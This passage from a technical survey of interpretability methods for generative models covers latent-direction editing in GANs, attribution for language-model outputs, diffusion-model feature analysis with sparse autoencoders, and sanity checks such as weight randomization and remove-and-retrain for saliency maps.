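
In their linear model, the attribute's score changes in proportion to $\alpha$. The table shows how often a Progressive GAN's codes fell on the correct side of the boundary.

| Faces tested | Pose (%) | Smile (%) | Age (%) | Gender (%) | Eyeglasses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clear cases | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| 480,000 random faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

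A straight boundary works well for clear cases but only moderately well for ordinary faces, many of which are presumably borderline. The figure for eyeglasses is hard to judge because, if few of the faces have glasses, a classifier that always answered "no glasses" might do as well.

The direction works only over a limited range. With a code of 512 numbers, fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary. When Shen and colleagues moved codes much further than that, the face turned into a different person. The method can also find directions for properties other than facial attributes. After labelling 4,000 badly generated faces, Shen and colleagues found a "quality" direction that repaired some of the faults.

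**Principal components.** Härkönen and colleagues' method, GANSpace, needs no labels. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. GANSpace samples many of StyleGAN's intermediate codes $w$, computes their principal components, and moves $w$ along them. PCA is useful on these codes because they vary more in some directions than in others, whereas the noise varies equally in all directions.

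BigGAN, another image generator, has no intermediate code, so GANSpace applies PCA to the activations of an early layer and then uses regression to find the noise direction that corresponds to each component.

Härkönen and colleagues found that only about the first 20 components changed the viewpoint or layout in the models they examined. In a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, they held the first eight components fixed and randomised the other 504. The pose stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance changed. When they held eight random directions fixed instead, almost everything changed.

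Many components still mix several attributes. One leading component for faces, for example, turned the head but also changed the apparent gender. Applying it only in the first three layers of the generator turned the head with less change to other attributes, so a user has to find a range of layers as well as a direction.

**Weights.** SeFa doesn't need to generate any pictures to find its directions. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models*, describe it as a closed-form method that uses eigenvectors of the weights. Suppose the first layer computes $Az + b$. A step $\alpha n$ changes its output by $\alpha An$, whatever the starting code. SeFa looks for the direction of length 1 that makes this change largest:

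$$n^* = \arg\max_{\lVert n\rVert = 1}\lVert An\rVert^2$$

The solution is the eigenvector of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalue, and the next eigenvectors give further directions. If the layer multiplies the first number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, the first direction is $(1, 0)$. PCA on the output of such a layer leads to the same directions, because normally distributed noise spreads furthest where the weights stretch it most. Both methods assume that a large change in an early layer also changes the picture in a meaningful way.

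Voynov and Babenko's method trains a set of directions together with a second network. This network takes the pictures generated before and after a shift and predicts which direction was used. Training adjusts the directions to make this prediction easier, so directions with similar effects tend to become less alike. However, directions that are easy to tell apart are not necessarily ones that people can describe.

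There is little quantitative evidence about which method is best. Härkönen and colleagues compared GANSpace with supervised methods, including the face directions of Shen and colleagues, by looking at example pictures. They judged the results remarkably close, though GANSpace made slightly more unwanted changes. They had picked the matching edits by hand, which favours GANSpace.

### Removing one attribute from another

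A direction for age may also add glasses, because older people wear them more often. Shen and colleagues correct this by subtracting the part of the age direction that points along the glasses direction. With $n_1$ for age and $n_2$ for glasses, both of length 1, the new direction is

$$n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

Suppose $n_1 = (1, 0)$ and $n_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their inner product is 0.6, so the new direction is

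$$(1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

Its inner product with $n_2$ is $0.384 - 0.384 = 0$, so moving along it leaves the glasses score unchanged. Its inner product with $n_1$ is 0.64, so a step of the same $\alpha$ raises the age score only 64 per cent as much as before.

The loss grows quickly as the directions become more alike. With an inner product of 0.95, the same step would raise the age score by less than 10 per cent of the original amount. A user could take a larger step, but might leave the region of codes that the generator normally receives. The correction also works only for attributes that somebody has labelled. If the age direction also changes the background, subtracting the glasses direction won't necessarily fix that.

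### Names and attributes that move together

PCA, SeFa and the shift-recognition method return directions without names. Wei and colleagues note that a person often has to look at a direction's effect and label it. GANSpace includes an interface with sliders and a field for the name. A name based on a few traversals may not hold elsewhere. Härkönen and colleagues found that a BigGAN direction that makes pictures bluer can mean winter for some classes and night for others. Labelled examples avoid this problem, but users then find only the attributes they already had in mind.

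Attributes that occur together in the training pictures also tend to change together in a traversal. When Härkönen and colleagues made a car sportier, the background became an open road, while family cars appeared in woods or city streets. They suggest that this reflects how advertisers photograph cars. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth as well. Some edits, such as adding wrinkles to a child's face or lipstick to a man's, had no effect.

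A traversal can't show whether such a link comes from the chosen direction or from the generator. Changing the direction can help only if some other code produces a sports car in the woods, which would show that the generator can separate car type from background. The earlier interventions on single StyleGAN2 style parameters disturbed other attributes less than latent directions did, which suggests that at least some of these links come from the direction.

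### Converting a photograph to a code

All these methods start from a code, but a real photograph doesn't come with one. An autoencoder's encoder can supply it. For a GAN, users have to search for the code $c^*$ whose picture $G(c^*)$ comes closest to the photograph, which is called GAN inversion. Bau and colleagues searched in a similar way for activations that would reproduce photographs of missing objects. Searching by gradient descent typically takes thousands of steps, and the result depends on the starting point. A trained encoder finds a code in a single pass, but that code is often less accurate, so hybrid methods refine it by gradient descent.

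As with StyleGAN2's style parameters, a less constrained search for a photograph's code gives a more accurate copy that is harder to edit. Suppose a generator draws two pixels of the same brightness from a single number, so $G(c) = (c, c)$. For a photograph with the values $(3, 1)$, the best code is 2, which gives the inaccurate copy $(2, 2)$. If the user sets a separate number for each pixel, 3 and 1 give a perfect copy. But the generator never used two different numbers during training, so editing directions found on ordinary codes may not work on this pair.

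Real methods involve the same choice. StyleGAN normally sends one intermediate code of 512 numbers to every layer. Many inversion methods give each of 18 layers its own code, or 9,216 numbers in total. Wei and colleagues write that even these are too few to capture fine details, so some methods also store corrections to the generator's internal feature maps. These corrections keep a fixed spatial layout, which makes the picture harder to edit.

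Another method, PTI, adjusts the generator's weights until it reproduces the photograph. This preserves details that the original generator couldn't produce, but the traversal then describes the adjusted network. Without such an adjustment, the traversal describes the copy $G(c^*)$, so the explanation omits any detail of the photograph that the copy lacks.

### Exploring with sliders and maps

Interactive tools let people search for directions themselves. GANSlider gives the user a slider for each of the leading principal components. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that one set of components for the whole latent space fits badly where the codes lie on a curved surface. Their tool, *LatentGandr*, divides the codes into neighbourhoods and computes separate components for each. The user picks a neighbourhood from a map of thumbnails, then chooses from grids of pictures that vary along two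 components at a time.

Six local components represented the codes for pictures of wild animals more accurately than eight global ones. But when fifteen students tried to recreate six target pictures with each of two tools, LatentGandr and GANSlider, using eight components in both, their results were about as close to the targets with either tool. LatentGandr also took more interactions and more time. The paper's conclusion that LatentGandr "outperforms" tools based on global components therefore holds for the geometric tests but not for the students' accuracy. The targets came from the same generator that the students used, so the test also avoided the errors of converting a photograph into a code.

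The students found both tools somewhat opaque. Some sliders changed several features at once, others had overlapping effects, and students asked for labels. They preferred LatentGandr for finding a starting point and GANSlider for fine adjustments. Li and colleagues plan to extend their tool to diffusion models. However, Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues caution in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2026) that latent-space methods for autoencoders and GANs don't transfer easily to generators that work in many steps.

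## Explaining outputs produced in many steps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A diffusion model starts from noise and applies the same network many times, each time to the picture from the previous run. Both models produce large outputs, as a GAN does, and run in a loop, as a recurrent network does. To explain such an output, a user has to choose which part to explain and at which step.

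The explanation can depend heavily on these choices. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the whole input can receive attribution, integrated gradients for the token "noir" give most of the credit to "Le chien est", because these words help predict the next one. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive attribution, most of the credit goes to "black".

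### The log-probability of a text

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th output token, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of output tokens before it. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its target scalar. Each term is what a classifier would return if its classes were the tokens in the vocabulary. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore treats each step as a classification whose input is one token longer than in the previous step, so methods built for classifiers can explain it. If a method is linear in the function it explains, its attributions for the whole text are the sum of its attributions for the individual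 tokens.

Nguyen applied integrated gradients to one output token at a time on 120 questions answered by OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model. The tokens the model had already written received 29 per cent of the attribution, and the question received 25 per cent. Because the model wrote those earlier tokens in response to the question, the question's smaller share does not mean that it mattered less. Nguyen calls the mistake of concluding that it did the self-attribution fallacy.

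When a summary contains an invented fact, attribution over all the text may point to the words just before the error, which suggests changing how the model generates text. Attribution over only the source document, with the summary held fixed, may instead point to a misleading passage in the source.

OLMoE also causes a problem for completeness. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and this selection can change suddenly along the path that integrated gradients follow from the baseline to the real input. If the score jumped from 0 to 1 halfway along the path and was flat everywhere else, integrated gradients would attribute nothing to the input, although the score changed by 1. Nguyen found a large gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the score, and holding the selection fixed reduced it substantially.

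Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue more generally that linear approximations miss much of what happens in these models. They add second derivatives, which capture some of the interactions between tokens, and report more faithful attributions than existing methods produce. Part of their evidence comes from a benchmark they compiled.

### Two tokens by hand

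Suppose the prompt is "Which city has the Golden Gate Bridge?" and the model answers "San Francisco" in two tokens. The table shows made-up probabilities for this answer with and without the words "Golden Gate" in the prompt.

| | "San" | "Francisco" after "San" | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.891 |
| Without "Golden Gate" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Difference in log-probability | 2.89 | 0.10 | 2.99 |

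With the preceding token held fixed, "Golden Gate" gets a score of 2.89 for "San" but only 0.10 for "Francisco", because "Francisco" is almost certain after "San" whatever the question. But the prompt determines the second token by determining the first. If the model answers the shortened question from scratch, "Francisco" is the second token only 4.5 per cent of the time instead of 89.1 per cent, assuming it never follows any first token other than "San".

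The score for the whole answer, 2.99, includes this indirect effect. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token with this kind of log ratio, which compares the probability of the whole response with and without that token's information. A method can instead keep the scores for single tokens and link them in a graph, so that a user can trace "Francisco" back to "San" and "San" back to "Golden Gate".

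However, the log-probability of a fixed text depends on its exact wording. If a small change to the prompt makes the model answer "It's San Francisco", the original wording becomes much less likely even though the answer is the same. A user who cares about the content can instead have the model answer each altered prompt and compare the answers.

### MExGen: comparing whole outputs

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced MExGen, a method that supports both kinds of comparison, in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. It alters parts of the input and expresses the effect on the output as a single number. One option keeps the original output fixed and uses the average log-probability of its tokens. The others compare a newly generated text with the original, for example by the similarity of their codes from a text encoder. These need only the model's output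 text, so they also work for commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

Long inputs would need too many runs if the method tested every word. MExGen therefore scores sentences first and then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. It offers three ways to compute the scores:

- leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time
- L-SHAP, which computes approximate Shapley values using only the neighbouring parts
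- C-LIME, which removes a few parts at a time and fits a linear model to the results

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings on news summaries by removing the highest-scoring parts, up to 20 per cent of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion weights, on the news article collections XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. They could access the model only through its text output. Higher numbers are better.

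| Method | XSUM | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| MExGen with C-LIME | 21.3 | 31.7 |
| MExGen with L-SHAP | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| MExGen with leave-one-out | 18.4 | 28.3 |
| PartitionSHAP | 20.0 | 30.7 |

C-LIME only slightly beat PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in a widely used Shapley library, and leave-one-out did worse. Leave-one-out probably suffers because news articles often repeat their main facts, so removing one sentence may change little. C-LIME's lead over PartitionSHAP was larger for DistilBart, a small summarisation model, where the researchers used log-probabilities (14.7 against 10.7 on XSUM). In both cases, the test used the same measure of output change that the methods had used to compute their scores.

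Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations to 88 machine learning practitioners. Explanations based on log-probabilities did better on most automated tests, but the participants rated those based on text similarity as more faithful. The researchers point out that these ratings measure perception, not fidelity. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the method to three newer language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, scoring sentences first and then the words in the top-scoring sentence.

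Dehghani (2025) applies the same approach to pictures in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, varying the words of an instruction to an image editor and measuring how the result changes. With the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the editor produced snowy scenes when the word "snowing" was kept, but not otherwise. This shows that the word mattered, but not when or where in the network it took effect.

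### How a diffusion model makes a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes part of that noise and repeats these steps, often 50 times. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed code and uses the decoder of a variational autoencoder to turn the final code into a picture. Its network is a U-Net, which shrinks its feature maps to a grid of 8 by 8 positions in the middle and then enlarges them. Skip connections carry information past the middle. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, where each position in the picture draws information from the words.

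Some language models also work this way, filling in a masked text over several steps in no fixed order. Nguyen distinguishes three questions about a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris": which words in the prompt led to "Paris", what explains a half-finished text, and which step made the answer "Paris" instead of another capital. To answer the last question, one can disturb a single step, let the process finish and measure how much the probability of the final answer changes. Attributing the answer to words can't show which step determined it.

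### DAAM: linking words to image regions

Cross-attention produces a weight for every word at every position, and the weights at each position add up to 1. DAAM, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses them to make a heatmap for each word. It enlarges the word's weights to the size of the picture and adds them up over layers and steps:

$$D_w(i,j) = \sum_{\ell,\,t} A_w^{(\ell,t)}(i,j)$$

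where $A_w^{(\ell,t)}(i,j)$ is the enlarged weight of word $w$ at position $(i,j)$ in layer $\ell$ at step $t$. This technique works for models with a U-Net, such as Stable Diffusion, as Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) note in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*.

Adding up the weights from all the steps hides when a word mattered. A position with weights of 0.9 at an early step and 0.1 at a late one has the same total as one with the two weights reversed. The weights also show only where a layer drew information from, not how much that information changed the picture. The text encoder has already mixed information between the words, so the vector for "apple" may also describe the basket it lies in. As the comparison of recommendation models showed, attention weights can be a poor guide to what influenced an output, so a clear map isn't enough to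 show that a word caused what appears there.

### h-space: editing the middle layer

The activations in the middle of the U-Net form what researchers call h-space. Kwon and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding a vector $\Delta h$ to these activations can change attributes such as a smile. As He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *CASL*, the method, Asyrp, changes only one part of the update at each step. Let $\epsilon$ be the predicted noise and $\alpha_t$ a number that rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. The estimate of the finished picture at step $t$ is

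$$P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

and the next, slightly less noisy picture is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

Steps count down, so $t-1$ comes after $t$. The second term adds back some of the noise. Suppose $\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.52$, and an edit raises $\epsilon$ by 1 at one position. The first term falls by 0.72 and the second rises by 0.69, so the two changes nearly cancel. Asyrp uses the edited $\epsilon$ only in $P_t$ and keeps the original in the second term, which leaves the full change of −0.72.

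### When layout and style settle

To find out when a picture's layout and style settle, Tinaz and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders on the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at an early, a middle and a late step. Each autoencoder turned vectors of 1,280 numbers into 5,120 possible features, with only a few active at a time. They labeled the features by comparing where each was active with the regions that detection and segmentation networks marked in the finished picture. The method resembles GAN Dissection, but they required an overlap of at least 0.5 for a label, ten times GAN Dissection's threshold.

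They then used the labels to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. At the first step, when the model's estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable, the predicted regions already overlapped the real ones by about 0.26. The predictions were much better by the middle of the process and improved little after that.

An overlap of 0.26 is rough, but it shows that the model starts arranging the scene immediately. It doesn't show that the arrangement is already fixed, because with the deterministic sampling that Tinaz and colleagues used, the starting noise and the prompt determine the whole picture, which makes the layout predictable in principle from the start. Interventions can show whether the layout can still be changed.

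Tinaz and colleagues tried to make ten kinds of object, such as dogs and books, appear in a chosen quarter of the picture by strengthening each object's features there and suppressing them elsewhere. In a second experiment, they added a feature for a cartoon look, a beach or a painting at every position and used CLIP to measure whether the picture moved closer to that concept. The last column shows how much this second edit changed the picture's appearance, where 0 means no change.

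| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Closer to the chosen style | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the early and late style percentages in its text, but the individual results in its table support the order given here.)

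Early edits could move objects, but style edits at that stage rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Style edits made in the middle stage worked and mostly kept the layout, but an attempt to move a large book at that stage turned a teacup into a book instead. Late edits changed only small details of texture. The 78 per cent success rate for late style edits overstates their effect, because any increase in similarity, however small, counted as a success.

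The experiment is good evidence that layout settles before style, but weaker evidence that nothing can change the layout after the early stage. Tinaz and colleagues set the strength of the layout edits to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the late stage. The late stage covered half as much of the process as each of the other two. They also edited only the middle of the U-Net, and they suspect that skip connections carry information around their edits. A stronger edit, or one in several layers, might still move an object after the early stage.

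### Following a feature from step to step

Separate sparse autoencoders have no features in common, so a researcher can't directly follow one feature from the first step to the last. A single sparse autoencoder trained on all the steps together would allow this, but most of the activity at one step carries over to the next. Suppose a feature appears at the third of six steps and stays, with the activations

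$$(0,\,0,\,4,\,4,\,4,\,4)$$

A sparse autoencoder has to represent the same content four times. If it receives only the part of each activation that the previous one doesn't predict, the sequence becomes

$$(0,\,0,\,4,\,0,\,0,\,0)$$

and shows exactly when the feature entered.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) used this idea in ReSAE, the method presented in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. They fitted a linear model to predict each activation from the previous one, then trained one sparse autoencoder on the first activation and all the prediction errors. They used six steps of the denoising process in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with five transitions between them. In ReSAE, 64 per cent of the features had at least three fifths of their activity (measured by squared size) at a single transition, compared with 4 per cent for a sparse autoencoder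 trained on the raw sequences.

Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features show when something changed during generation. They switched the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps, then used a simple classifier to predict the step from the change in the features. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Sparse autoencoder | Follows features over time | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features |
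|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step, on prediction errors | No | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Shared by all steps | Yes | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Whole sequence, raw activations | Yes | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Whole sequence, prediction errors (ReSAE) | Yes | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The separate autoencoders did best with all features because each feature belongs to one step, so its activity identifies that step. ReSAE was the most accurate of the designs that can follow a feature across steps. Even without a trained classifier, the timing of the five ReSAE features that changed most identified the right step in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the raw version.

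ReSAE times changes better but reconstructs the raw activations less well, capturing 47 per cent of their variance compared with 58 per cent for the raw version. On a diffusion transformer, a newer design without a U-Net, ReSAE also located changes better than a shared autoencoder. But Yeung and colleagues studied one layer of each model, and they acknowledge that knowing when a feature changes doesn't show what the feature means or whether it causes anything.

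### GAN findings in diffusion models

Diffusion models, like GANs, leave out some objects. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared real photographs with pictures that four diffusion models generated from the same captions. They encoded both sets with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the codes into 32,000 concepts. The diffusion models produced too few bird feeders and DVDs and too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Since this method examines only finished pictures, it can't show where in the generator the problem arises. As with the segmentation of GAN pictures, a concept may also seem missing because the model draws it badly.

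Diffusion models also have internal features that match objects and change the picture when switched on. The effect depends on context, as with the GAN that could not be made to draw a door in the sky. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion weights. The autoencoders' features were easier to interpret than single neurons, but switching on an anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" and not for "A person".

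Someone editing a diffusion model has to choose the steps as well as the feature, because an edit made once no longer applies to the whole picture. Shabalin and colleagues edited the first five of seven steps because editing all seven caused visible artefacts. They had trained most of their sparse autoencoders on pictures made in a single step, so the features may have fitted the later steps badly.

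### How clean the directions are

Researchers disagree about whether diffusion models have latent directions as clean as those in GANs. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition*, argue that the noisy picture is hard to edit directly because the process that follows is complicated. They split the picture into components ranked by strength and found that the components controlling an attribute change rank from step to step. In Stable Diffusion, this makes it hard to predict what each component controls. Changes at noisier steps affected pose or gender, while changes at cleaner steps affected details such as the texture of a belt, which fits the timing that Tinaz and colleagues found.

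The argument for clean directions is based on h-space. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) describe this space as linear and stable, with directions that users can reuse at other steps and with other starting noise. They compared the activations for neutral prompts such as "a doctor" with those for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". The neutral prompts for chefs, construction workers and police officers had activations closer to the male version. The model also generated the fewest pictures of women for professions that were closer to the male version in h-space.

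Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the raw activations are noisy and depend strongly on the step, so they use an add-on that retrains the model to estimate the finished picture in one pass, and they read the activations from that pass. The stable directions they find come from the retrained model and are therefore weaker evidence about the original. A profession that resembles the male version also doesn't show that gender has its own direction, since the male and female prompts may also differ in age, clothing or background.

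In tests by He and colleagues, Asyrp's direction for smiling also changed the person's identity, hairstyle and gender. To make cleaner edits, their method, CASL, trains a sparse autoencoder on h-space and learns which of its features belong to each attribute. They measured precision by dividing the change in the intended attribute by the average change in other attributes. For smiling, CASL scored 4.47 and Asyrp 3.20, but results varied widely between pictures, with standard deviations of 2.32 and 2.18. The gains were smaller for edits toward a larger nose (1.06 against 0.94), youth (1.82 against 1.69) and a beard (2.16 against 1.74). A face-recognition score gives clearer evidence for smiling. It is higher when the faces before and after the edit match more closely, and it was 0.57 with CASL and 0.24 with Asyrp.

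CASL's edit also depends on which features are active in the picture, whereas a GAN edit can add the same direction to any picture. This suggests that diffusion models can support fairly precise edits without having one clean direction per attribute. GAN directions have side effects too, such as an age direction that adds glasses. He and colleagues compared only methods for diffusion models, so their scores can't show whether GANs or diffusion models have cleaner directions.

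## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A heatmap that outlines the bird in a photograph looks convincing whether or not the network used the bird. Researchers don't know which pixels the network actually used, so they have to test the heatmap indirectly. Most of these tests come from work on classifiers, and some lose their meaning when the model has no labels, reuses its weights at every step or produces an image.

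### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change when the network's weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and comparing the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

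The maps from plain gradients changed in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, which weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers had scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that, on images, all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to scrambled weights.

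Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result, and a linear model shows why. Suppose a picture has pixel values (5, 0, 0, 3) and the model has weights (2, 1, −1, 1). Gradient times input gives (10, 0, 0, 3). With random weights (−1, 2, 1, 0.5), it gives (−5, 0, 0, 1.5). The first score changes sign, but black pixels score zero whatever the weights, so a map of absolute values still shows the same two bright pixels, here in the same order. In deep networks, the outline of a bird stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after scrambling fell to about zero almost immediately.

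A map can also stay much the same after the weights are scrambled because it is correct for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond only to the digit. They built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows the method depends on the weights in some tasks.

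Useless maps can pass the test too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a common measure of similarity between maps depends on their covariance. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different and get nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in the test.

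Binder and colleagues also showed that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a correct map leaves the lake dark both before and after scrambling. In a ResNet, a classifier with skip connections, the 1,000 class scores before and after scrambling one layer were clearly correlated. LRP and guided backpropagation did badly on the scrambling test but beat gradients on an occlusion test. Binder helped to invent LRP, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on it. Scrambling can expose a method that ignores the model, but it is a poor way to rank methods that use the model.

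### Scrambling a model that has no classes

Weight scrambling needs no labels, so it is easy to apply to other models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests to networks that locate objects. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) scrambles the weights of a graph network that models the Earth system and compares each map with both the raw input and the maps of the scrambled networks. The comparison with the input can reveal the problem in the four-pixel example.

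An autoencoder's reconstruction error needs more care. With small random weights, an autoencoder outputs values close to zero, so the squared error at each pixel $x_i$ is roughly $x_i^2$ and the error map looks like the input image. A trained autoencoder that fails to rebuild an unfamiliar object could produce a similar map, and both maps would correctly show the model's reconstruction error.

Autoencoders also have no labels to shuffle. One could instead shuffle each sensor's readings separately across the training records, which keeps each sensor's range but destroys the relations between sensors. If an autoencoder is trained on the shuffled data, the explanation for a fault that breaks one of those relations should change.

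A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so scrambling even one weight matrix affects the whole sequence. Small random weights also put every forget gate of an LSTM near 0.5, so the direct contribution of early readings almost vanishes and the attribution map highlights the last few steps. If the trained network's map looks similar, the cause could be the architecture, the attribution method, or a real reliance on recent readings.

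Randomizing an image generator's weights turns its pictures into noise, so a segmentation network finds no objects to match with the generator's units. This randomization test works better for tools that need only the activations, such as sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature by having a separate language model describe it from texts that activated it, then use the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts activated the feature.

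For the larger models, the trained and random versions got similar scores. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores were close to chance.

A random transformer still passes on the differences between words, which may be enough to produce features that respond to a single token and are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The descriptions of the random models' features may therefore be accurate, but a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Researchers who label the features of a diffusion model could run the same comparison with a randomised copy.

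Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder without changing the language model. In one version they fixed the directions of the features at random values, in another they fixed the patterns that activate the features, and in a third they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. Ordinary sparse autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability, compared with 0.87 for the restricted ones.

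The limit on movement still lets training shape these features considerably. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. In the 2,304-dimensional space of the main experiment, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The versions with completely fixed parts are therefore stricter controls.

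### Deleting the evidence and retraining

Deletion tests can be misleading because the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this problem by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new classifier trained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the drop came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance rather than the missing information.

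The ROAR test (remove and retrain) replaces the pixels that an explanation method scores highest in every training and test picture, trains five classifiers from scratch on the altered pictures, and measures their accuracy. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random ranking or an edge detector does. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, did much better.

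Retraining can make a correct map look wrong, because the new network may not rely on the same evidence as the original. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and a network uses only the first. A correct map marks that pixel. If it is removed, a retrained network can use the second pixel and classify just as well, so the map appears to be wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once every copy of the information is gone.

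*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) describes the opposite case. Suppose the label always equals pixel 1, but some networks use pixel 1 and others mistakenly use pixel 2. A method that always names pixel 1 gets a perfect ROAR score, even though its map doesn't depend on which network it is explaining.

ROAR gives better scores to maps with large connected regions. On bird photographs, retrained classifiers reached 71 per cent accuracy when half the pixels were missing at random positions, but only 28 per cent when the missing half formed a single rectangle. Neither choice of pixels used the model. Blurring an attribution map connects its bright regions without adding information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore score well partly because their maps are smoother.

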